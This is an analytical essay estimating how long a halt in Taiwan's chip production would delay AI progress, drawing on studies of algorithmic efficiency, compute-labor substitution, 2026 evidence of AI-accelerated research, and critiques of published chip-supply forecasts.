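In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much past progress depended on growing compute. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, the usual design for language models before 2017, to Transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to a factor of 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

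The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one. If that trend continued to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would give a 352-fold gain. Using more training data relative to model size would multiply that by 3.7, and all other changes would multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

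This result depends on extending a line four or five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It also conflicts with Ho and colleagues, who looked for this kind of scale dependence in their data and found almost none. But compute and methods improved together in those data, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the experiments deserve more weight on this point. A smaller study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), also supports the experimental result. It reports that three improvements that work at any scale together gave a small model a 3.5-fold gain, while the Transformer gives large models a 10- to 50-fold gain.

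Several results show how fast methods improve at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues' 76-fold gain over 11 years comes to about 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, which together come to about 1.9-fold a year.

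Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. They think it helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits. Such research would lose much of its value in a halt, though the researchers could work on something else. Data work would still be useful, but perhaps less so than in these experiments, since large models seem to tolerate poor data better than small ones do.

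Rates of 1.5- to 1.9-fold are probably too low for a halt in compute growth, because compute would stay at the scale of today's largest runs, around 10²⁷ FLOP. A new algorithm that works well only in large models would help immediately, and labs would lose only the further gain from scaling it up later. Davidson (2026) makes a similar point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months or a year before. In Davidson's example, with invented numbers, a measured gain of 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold once compute is held constant.

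Under the last section's equation, with its middle value for how fast ideas get harder to find, algorithms that were improving 1.6-fold a year at the start of a three-year halt would improve 2.4-fold in total by its end. A starting rate of 2.5-fold a year gives a total gain of 3.7-fold, 3-fold gives 4.3-fold, and 10-fold gives 7.9-fold. Matching the no-halt path would take a gain of about 420-fold if algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and far more if they improve tenfold. So scale dependence affects the result less than the fact that ideas get harder to find while experiments stop growing. Only a large increase in research labor, mostly from AI, could change that.

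### What Chinese labs achieved with fewer chips

People who expect better algorithms to make up for lost chips often point to China. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, according to Josephson. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on somewhat better chips. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, along with a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic.

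An 11-fold saving is far more than five months of ordinary progress would explain. Even at tenfold a year, algorithms would improve only 2.6-fold in that time. But the comparison covers only final training runs. At two other Chinese developers, these account for 12 to 23 percent of research compute spending, so DeepSeek may have used several times as much compute on the experiments behind the model as on the final run. Josephson also notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale. DeepSeek could find them because it had a large cluster, even if its American rivals had larger ones.

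Another method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early demonstration in which a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. That saving of about 33-fold leaves out the compute that went into the original. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, but says it isn't the whole reason Chinese models keep up. There seems to be no public measure of how much any Chinese lab has relied on it.

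Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as MIRI estimates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model in about seven to ten months. This is consistent with Chinese labs staying fairly close behind with far fewer chips. But the estimate is little help in predicting how fast the leader could advance if its own compute stopped growing, because nobody would be training larger models for the leader to learn from.

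Chinese labs also kept getting some new chips. Their record is good evidence that a lab with little compute can stay useful and competitive. But no lab has yet kept up the normal pace of frontier progress on a fixed set of chips.

### Whether AI researchers could replace experiments

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Let *C* be research compute and *L* research labor, both set to 1 today. A standard formula for the speed of research is then

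speed = (½ × *C*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is negative, compute limits research however much labor there is. As *L* grows without end, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/*ρ*).

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that compute would stop AI research from accelerating on its own. It borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which makes *ρ* about −0.4 and the ceiling about six times today's speed. Davidson (2025) replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from small changes in the number of workers, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands and make it smarter and faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with fixed compute could run more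 experiments.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these don't take less compute as the frontier advances. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. Josephson finds this fair but incomplete, because an experiment on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run but still uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years ago.

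Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they could check how strongly the labs shifted from people to compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make additional researchers useless without additional experiments.

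Neither number is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu, for lack of data, assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. In the second version, this is almost the same as assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The table instead uses the formula to show what a tenfold increase in research labor, with compute fixed, would do under three assumptions.

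| Elasticity | Research speed | Highest possible speed | Effect of 1% less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 2.4 times today's | about 6 times today's | −0.7% |
| 1 | 3.2 times today's | no limit | −0.5% |
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 4.6 times today's | no limit | −0.2% |

The last column matters most for judging the effect of a halt. Automation would speed up research in all three cases, but it would do so without a halt too, and AI researchers would then have more chips to work with. At today's level of labor, 1 percent less compute lowers research speed by 0.5 percent in every row. If the manufacturing figure is right, automating research raises that to 0.7 percent, so AI research would become both faster and more dependent on chips. Automation would reduce the damage from a halt only if labor and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily.

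A commenter on Davidson's post shows a weakness in the formula by imagining a single slow researcher, Bob, who has all of today's compute. With *ρ* at −0.4, the formula implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster than Bob's alone. Real labs already progress much faster than Bob would. The limit on the speedup therefore depends on how close research already is to being limited by compute, which nobody has measured.

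The two sides' estimates overlap. Davidson puts the chance that software multiplies effective compute by 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 percent. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, puts the chance of progress on that scale at about 15 percent. Both are estimating what would happen once AI has automated AI research. If software improved that much, the chips lost in a three-year halt would hardly matter, since they would have multiplied the world's compute by only about 16. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are too unreliable to settle the question. One useful experiment would be to limit some researchers' compute and see how much their progress slows.

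### What happened in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, where METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from this estimate that algorithms must have been improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, since they are only one source of progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must then have become 4 to 9 times as productive, and perhaps 10 times by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

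The same arithmetic is less encouraging if the supply of new chips halts. Doubling the pace of progress took a roughly tenfold gain in labor at a company whose compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If compute had been fixed, part of that gain would only have offset the missing chips. The public version of METR's report also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The speed-up may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation. Three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where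 software can check answers automatically. A one-time gain from a new training method wouldn't make up for missing chips year after year.

OpenAI also shows clear signs of AI assistance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. But coding is only one step in research. Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed one new model's unusually strong result to more compute and organizational investment.

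In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). Perhaps the situation had changed in the weeks since the October report, or perhaps he spoke more loosely in an interview than a formal report would. If the October report is closer to the truth, Google DeepMind's progress depended heavily on the kind of growth that a halt would end.

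OpenAI's pretraining results are even harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the prediction errors behind METR's finding of a sevenfold faster decline, but they cover only 13 models. Some of the pattern may be a measurement artifact, as one critic suggested, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plain explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and trained on much more compute. This seems at least as likely as a sudden surge in AI-made discoveries. If it is right, the drop shows that ideas keep well (the next section considers ideas stored up during a halt), but also that OpenAI needed a larger run to get the full benefit.

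The slow years before the drop may be a better guide to what would happen in a halt. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the finished models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining error, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining error doesn't measure, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So a long stall in one kind of training need not stop progress.

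According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that if labs ever agreed to limit pretraining, they would likewise try to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. Labs would have the same incentives if the supply of new chips stopped, but much less spare compute to act on them. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2025, while pretraining was still stalled. Without new chips, OpenAI would have had to take the compute for reinforcement learning from experiments or paying customers.

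## Estimating the rebound when supply returns

OpenAI's pretraining seems to have stalled for two years and then advanced sharply using accumulated research. The whole industry might rebound in a similar way once chips started arriving again. But after a three-year halt, AI would be so far behind where it would otherwise have been that the gap would keep growing even if compute doubled in one year.

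Researchers call stored-up potential of this kind an overhang. The research group AI Impacts uses "hardware overhang" to describe when companies could switch large amounts of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as someone developed the software. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would produce nearly the opposite, because the software would be ready before the hardware needed to run it.

### What would build up

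Under the earlier equation for algorithmic progress, algorithms would become roughly 4 to 27 times as efficient over three years of constant compute. Developers would get most of this gain before supply returned, because they could use most improvements on the chips they already had. They would need to wait for more chips to benefit from methods that help only in larger training runs.

Chip designers could also keep improving their designs while the fabs were down. If each year's designs got a quarter more computing power from each wafer, three years of improvements would nearly double the computing power a restarted fab could produce. Some of that gain would arrive late because engineers find many design errors only by testing real chips.

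Half-finished data centers would be easier to use. Epoch AI typically assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Owners could do much of this work during the halt and have power and cooling ready when the racks arrived.

Unmet demand would build up too. Epoch AI estimates that with new chips arriving, the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, far more slowly than demand. Without new chips, the gap would widen faster. Companies would also have unspent chip budgets if their revenue held up.

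The AI boom began with an overhang of chipmaking capacity, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. That reserve is largely gone, and AI companies already use nearly all of the world's advanced packaging, so a rebound would depend on restarting or building factories.

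### What would fade

People and suppliers would be hardest to get back. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argues that venture capital can return quickly after a ban on a technology, but skilled people who have changed careers return slowly. In a halt, AI researchers would still have chips to work with, but packaging technicians and the crews who install servers might have to find other jobs. Small Taiwanese suppliers might not survive three years without customers.

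If governments paid for replacement factories, chip equipment makers would have more orders than they could fill. If companies instead waited for Taiwan to recover, equipment makers might cut staff, and customers would then wait even longer for machines.

Investors were nervous even with the fabs running. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes much of that autumn's fall in AI shares to doubts about revenue. It cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A halt in chip production could ease that worry by making existing chips more profitable, but a financial crash during a war could leave companies unable to pay for new chips.

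### Three paths for compute

Suppose compute on the no-halt path grows by a factor *g* each year, and compute after the halt grows by a factor *h*. If compute is at a share *R* of the no-halt path when supply returns, its share *n* years later is

*R* × (*h* / *g*)^*n*.

After three years of frozen hardware, *R* is about 6 percent if *g* is 2.5. The table shows compute as a share of the no-halt path for three growth rates after supply returns.

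| Outcome | On return | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old growth rate (2.5-fold a year) | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Partial catch-up (4-fold for two years, then 2.5-fold) | 6% | 10% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Overshoot (6-fold a year) | 6% | 15% | 37% | 88% | 212% |

If growth resumes at its old rate, compute stays permanently three years behind its earlier trend. Sixfold annual growth has a precedent in 2023 chip sales, but four years of it would take the frozen stock from 53 million H100-equivalents to about 69 billion, more than anyone could plausibly pay for.

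Overshoot becomes more realistic if growth would have slowed even without a halt. If spending stayed flat from 2026 on, the total without a halt would reach about 810 million H100-equivalents after seven years. A stock that stayed frozen for three years and then doubled every year for the next four would reach about 850 million. If chips kept delivering 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, the last doubling would require only about twice the 2026 level of annual spending.

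Such an overshoot could happen if many countries built fabs at once. A new fab takes four to five years to build, so fabs that governments started in 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032, after Taiwan's fabs had restarted. The extra supply could make AI compute very cheap for a while, and low prices would then discourage construction of the next round of fabs.

American warship building is a poor precedent for overshoot. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that the United States had seven fleet carriers before it entered the Second World War and built 27 more during it, after a treaty had limited naval building between the wars. But the war explains most of that increase. The discussion also reports that some tonnage data were wrong by a factor of ten.

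### A doubling after three frozen years

Suppose hardware stays frozen for three years and the world's AI compute then doubles in the fourth. On the steady path, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year.

The table sets effective compute to 1 at the start of the halt. If ideas get harder to find at the middle rate (*β* = 1), algorithms are 4.3 times as efficient at the end of the halt as at the start. With *λ* at 0.95, the doubling of experiment compute helps researchers improve them another 1.36-fold in the fourth year. In the optimistic case, algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, which gives the 27-fold gain.

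| | Ideas get harder to find | Algorithms keep tripling | Steady path |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three years | 4.3 | 27 | 422 |
| Growth in the fourth year | 2.7-fold | 6-fold | 7.5-fold |
| After four years | 12 | 162 | 3,164 |

Growth in the fourth year would seem fast after the halt. In the harder case, effective compute goes through more than three times as many doublings as in the year before. But it still grows more slowly than on the steady path, so the gap between the two widens from 98-fold to 270-fold. To keep the gap from widening, compute would have to grow 2.5-fold in the fourth year if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, and about 4.7-fold if ideas got harder to find.

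A larger jump could occur if a developer trained no new frontier model during the halt and then used all of its stored-up algorithms at once. Its next model would have 12 to 162 times the effective compute of its last one, equal to 15 to 30 months of steady progress. But a developer seems unlikely to wait while its rivals keep training on the chips they have.

Doubling the stock in one year is a fairly optimistic assumption. If Taiwan immediately returned to its 2026 output and replacement factories kept running at their third-year rate, the stock would grow about 1.6-fold in a year with 2026 chip designs. Growth is about the same under the fast and slow replacement curves, because faster replacement also leaves a larger stock to double. With three years of design improvements, the stock could grow about 2.2-fold.

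### From new chips to new models

Fabs that restarted with empty production lines would need about four months to produce finished AI chips, and operators would need about three more months to get the chips running. Developers would then test ideas and prepare data before the final training run, though they could do some of this on older chips while they waited.

A large final training run might take three to nine months. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish ahead. The first models to rely mostly on new chips would therefore finish training about 10 to 16 months after the fabs restarted, and testing would add more time. Models that used a full year's worth of new chips would take roughly two years.

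A rich developer that bought most of the new chips could double its compute long before the industry as a whole did. At 2026 rates, designers would sell about 8 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter after shipments resumed, more than OpenAI's entire fleet of around 6 million. But customers would be paying very high prices for inference, so the developer might use many of its new chips to serve them.

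### The overhang argument

Much of the debate about overhangs concerns proposals to pause AI development for safety. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that chips would keep improving while large training runs were on hold. If computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would rise 16-fold in a decade, and developers could use that entire increase as soon as the pause ended. A sudden leap in AI capabilities would leave them little time to find and fix dangerous behavior.

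A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimates a far larger rebound after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give a 64-fold gain. Better algorithms would multiply that by at least another 64, and spending that doubled every year would multiply it by eight, giving a combined gain of about 32,000-fold.

The estimate for chips is much too high. If computing power per dollar grows 30 percent a year, it grows 2.2-fold in three years. Multiplying that by the 4.3-fold to 27-fold gain in algorithms and the same eightfold rise in spending gives a total gain of roughly 75-fold to 475-fold. Steady progress would produce a 422-fold gain over the same period, so even if developers could use all these gains at once, they would at best return to about the old trend.

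AI labs couldn't use all the new compute at once, partly because they learn from each increase in scale. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Researchers also might not find the algorithms that need larger scales until the new chips arrived.

Investors would also slow the rebound. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they prefer to expand compute perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further. Each tenfold step also adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model. After a three-year halt, the gap in compute would be 16-fold, or slightly more than one such step.

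*Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, so most of the inputs to a leap would be missing. It concedes that a spike would be less surprising if only one input, such as hardware production, had slowed. Losing Taiwan's factories would be close to that case. But hardware production is also the input that takes longest to restore, so the concession matters less than it seems.

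History offers little evidence that progress returns suddenly to trend after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely improved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get those engines, the record rose rapidly for two years, but it stalled again before quite reaching its old trend. This is only modest evidence about AI, because few technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then restarted.

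AI capabilities could also overshoot, eventually exceeding the level they would have reached without the shortage. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that scarce compute would push researchers to look for efficient methods they now neglect, some of which might also work at large scale. But those methods would have to be unusually good to make up for a 16-fold gap in compute.

### How a halt differs from an agreed pause

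Under most proposals for a slowdown, chips would keep arriving. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes one in which labs limit the compute they use for research but continue to deploy AI. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts AI capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and uses more of its chips to serve customers. The paper roughly estimates that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

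When such a limit ended, the company in the example could more than triple its research compute almost immediately by moving chips back to research. If the limit had lasted three years and the chip stock had grown 2.5-fold a year, the company might also have 16 times as many chips as at the start. After a halt in Taiwan, the company would have no such reserve of chips.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, likewise expects progress to snap back after a pause because chips and algorithms would have kept improving, though not all the way to the old path. The longer and stricter the pause, the larger the snapback. A supply halt would stop the growth of hardware and slow the search for algorithms, so a longer halt would mainly leave AI further behind.

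A temporary ban and a supply halt would also end differently. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened after scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. A supply halt would end when factories started shipping chips, without anyone having to agree to end it. Investors might lose interest in a technology that governments had banned, but in a chip shortage they would see from soaring prices how much customers wanted it.

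### Signs in the first year

Rents for old chips would probably be the quickest sign, since they rose in 2026 when chips ran short, even for four-year-old H100s. If rents fell steeply after supply returned while total use kept rising, new chips would be arriving faster than demand was growing. If rents and total use both fell, customers would be leaving.

The table gives other signs to watch in the first year after shipments resume. The thresholds are judgments.

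| Sign | Fast rebound | Slow rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Back to pre-halt output within six months | Finished dies pile up waiting for packaging |
| New servers | Running within weeks of delivery | Idle for months because parts or technicians are missing |
| Chip designs | Designs from the halt reach volume production | Fabs mostly make 2026 designs |
| Chipmaking equipment | Buyers pay deposits and machines arrive within a year | Buyers postpone orders until they see Taiwan's output |
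| Use of new chips | Developers reserve large clusters for training | Nearly all new chips go to serving customers |

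## Working out the total delay and testing published claims

A three-year halt in Taiwan's chip production would probably delay AI by about two years. The delay could be as short as 1.4 years or as long as three, depending mostly on how much algorithms improved while compute was not growing.

On the no-halt path, compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold. A New York Times article from July 2026, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, expects a similar pace for hardware, with the world's 20 million AI chips increasing tenfold by the end of 2028. (That forecast seems to treat growth in computing power as growth in the number of chips, which is slower because each new chip does more.)

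If effective compute grows *G*-fold during a halt of *T* years, AI has made the progress that would normally take ln *G* / ln 7.5 years. The rest of the halt is lost:

delay = *T* − ln *G* / ln 7.5.

The table applies this to a three-year halt under three assumptions about algorithms. The middle row uses the earlier equation for algorithmic progress with *β* = 1.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Same progress without a halt | Delay |
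|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops with compute | none | 0 years | 3 years |
| Algorithms slow as research compute stands still | 4.3-fold | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year | 27-fold | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

The middle row is the most believable. Researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had, but for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling, AI researchers would have to make up for all the missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues note that their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more hardware. If one began during the halt, the delay could be shorter than 1.4 years.

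The 2.3-year estimate also assumes that developers train each new model from scratch. A developer that kept training the same model could increase its effective compute about 17-fold in three years, which would shorten the delay to 1.6 years. Most developers would probably combine the two approaches, which is the main reason to expect a delay of about two years.

These delays are measured at the moment supply returns, and they could still grow afterward. Suppose algorithmic progress slows during the halt and compute then resumes its old growth, three years behind schedule. Research would end up three years behind too, because few ideas would be found during the halt compared with those found later with much more compute. The total delay would grow from 2.3 years when supply returned to 2.6 years one year later and 2.8 years the year after that, and would eventually approach three years.

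### What changes the result most

The next table starts from the 2.3-year delay and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the delay when supply returns |
|---|---|
| Algorithms keep tripling in efficiency | 11 months shorter |
| Progress stops with compute | 9 months longer |
| Developers keep training the same models | 8 months shorter |
| Ideas get harder to find more slowly (*β* = 0.5) or faster (*β* = 2) | 3 months shorter or longer |
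| 5% or 15% of chips fail each year | 1 or 4 months longer |
| Slow or fast replacement outside Taiwan | 1 or 4 months shorter |
| One developer wins 10% or 25% of other users' chips | 5 or 10 months shorter, for that developer only |
| Spending on chips would have stayed flat anyway | 2 months shorter |

Chip failures and replacement factories have little effect on the delay, and their effects roughly cancel. Even on the fast replacement curve, replacement factories make the installed base only 1.6 times as large after three years. Without a halt, effective compute would grow that much in three months.

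The growth rate of compute has little effect on the delay. If spending had stayed flat and there had been no halt, the world would have had four times the frozen stock of compute after three years, instead of 16 times. The delay falls only from 2.3 years to 2.1, because AI would also have advanced more slowly in that case. The effect of faster algorithmic progress depends on whether a shortage of research compute slows it. If algorithms normally improve tenfold a year, the delay is 2.4 years if the shortage slows that progress and about 10 months if it doesn't.

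Moving chips from serving users to training is harder to include in the total delay. A final training run that took half of OpenAI's inference chips could be six times as large as usual, equal to about 11 months of normal progress. If the run had to fit in one data center, the gain would be closer to seven months. But OpenAI could make this one-time move even without a halt.

The rebound matters more for later milestones. If compute grew fourfold a year for two years after supply returned, it would partly catch up, and the delay at the end of those two years would be about 2.1 years instead of 2.8 without a catch-up.

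### A six-month interruption and a permanent loss

A six-month interruption would delay AI by about three months, whether or not algorithmic progress slowed, because ideas would have little time to get harder to find. If progress stopped when compute stopped growing, the delay would be six months. That seems too pessimistic for such a short interruption, since operators would spend the first few months installing chips they had already bought.

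The delay from then on would depend on whether TSMC had kept expanding during the blockade. If the industry resumed its growth six months behind schedule, the delay would gradually rise toward six months. If shipments returned to the level they would have reached anyway, the world would be missing only the 33 million H100-equivalents it had failed to make, and a year later that gap would equal about two months of growth. But TSMC could hardly finish new fabs in Taiwan during a blockade, so the delay would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

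The delay from a permanent loss depends on when one measures it. If packaging outside Taiwan kept growing at the pace of the fast replacement curve, the world would have about 570 million H100-equivalents after ten years, ignoring wear and better chip designs. With flat spending and no loss, it would have had that many in just under six years, so compute would be about four years behind. AI would be about one year behind if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling regardless, and about four years behind if AI advanced only as fast as compute.

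The gap would be much larger, at more than seven years, if compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year for the whole decade. But that growth would multiply today's compute by about 9,500, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying for that much.

### Why timing matters

The same halt would delay some AI systems much more than others. The table shows how many months a three-year halt would delay a system, depending on when the system would otherwise have arrived. These delays are based on compute growing at its old rate again after the halt.

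| System due without a halt | Progress stops | Algorithms slow | Algorithms keep tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 months | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| In 6 months | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| In 1 year | 36 | 29 | 10 |
| In 2 years | 36 | 34 | 16 |

A system due in three months needs only 1.7 times today's effective compute, which algorithmic progress could supply in about seven months even if it slowed. A system due in a year needs 7.5 times today's effective compute, and if algorithmic progress slowed, developers couldn't reach that before chip supply recovered.

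The delay estimates for systems due soon are, if anything, too high. The developer of a model due in three months would already have the chips and might be training it when the fabs stopped. The model would probably arrive on time unless the developer lost the data center or used the chips for something else.

So a halt in December 2026 would delay systems expected in early 2027 only a little, but would greatly delay those expected in 2029. Someone who expects the most important systems within a year should predict a much smaller effect than someone who expects them in five years, even if both agree about chips, algorithms and the length of the halt.

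### Claims about chip production

Many of the published figures describe chip production, not AI. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a Chinese invasion "would remove the West's access to new AI chips". That is nearly right for the first year or two, but the West would still have the chips it had already installed.

The most alarming forecast, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes and calls apocalyptic, is that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The argument for it is that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, that other countries would have to relearn what Taiwanese engineers know about getting good yields, and that fabs elsewhere can't run without Taiwanese materials and parts, which would take years to replace.

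The point about engineers is sound, since most of TSMC's staff work in Taiwan. But the forecast can't be right about the amount of production. Bloomberg Economics counts 38 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic capacity and 69 percent of its less advanced capacity outside Taiwan. Missing inputs could idle many of those fabs for months, but output would stay at early-2000s levels for 15 years only if nobody found substitutes for those inputs in all that time. The forecast also predates production at TSMC's Arizona fab. It is more plausible as a guess about how long the world would take to replace everything Taiwan does at the same cost and quality.

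Morales goes further in *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*, suggesting that a war that devastated both Taiwan and South Korea would set electronics back 15 to 20 years. Losing South Korea would remove Samsung's fabs and most of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, so AI chip production would recover far more slowly than if only Taiwan's production stopped. Even then, engineers would still know how to design modern chips, and the AI chips already in data centers would still work.

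A milder version is that chip manufacturing would go back ten years or more. Critics usually reply that TSMC has fabs in other countries and that governments would do far more to restore supply than they did in the pandemic shortage. Defenders answer that the most advanced fabs are still in Taiwan and that a war would also disrupt Japan and South Korea. Rebuilding an industry as large and advanced as Taiwan's would have become by then might take about ten years, but four or five years is a better guess for returning to the 2026 output of AI chips.

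At the other end, Everstream, a supply-chain risk analysis company, cites an estimate that replacing Taiwan's semiconductor capacity would take three years and $350 billion. The cost is five to six times TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026, so it isn't absurd, though Taiwan's industry has grown since the estimate appeared. Three years is too short, since TSMC needs three to five years for a single new fab.

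Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* makes a narrower claim, citing an expert who warns that one well-placed Chinese missile could make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years. This is weak evidence about AI, because iPhones need far less advanced packaging than AI chips do, and factories in Arizona already make some of Apple's chips.

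*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the shortest figure, 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC. It takes this figure from an earlier report and doesn't explain how it was calculated. Catching up could mean matching TSMC's technology, matching its output or adapting its customers' designs for other manufacturers. Twenty months is reasonable for adapting designs in an emergency but far too short for matching TSMC's output, because its rivals have so little advanced fabrication and packaging capacity.

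The next table shows what each production claim would mean for AI if no new chips arrived for the whole period and growth then resumed. This assumption makes the claims comparable, but it is harsher than most of them because some production would survive.

| Claim | AI delay if algorithms keep tripling | AI delay if algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2000s output for 15 years | 6.8 years | 13.6 years |
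| Ten-year setback | 4.5 years | 8.8 years |
| Three years to replace capacity (Everstream) | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 months for rivals to catch up | 9 months | 14 months |

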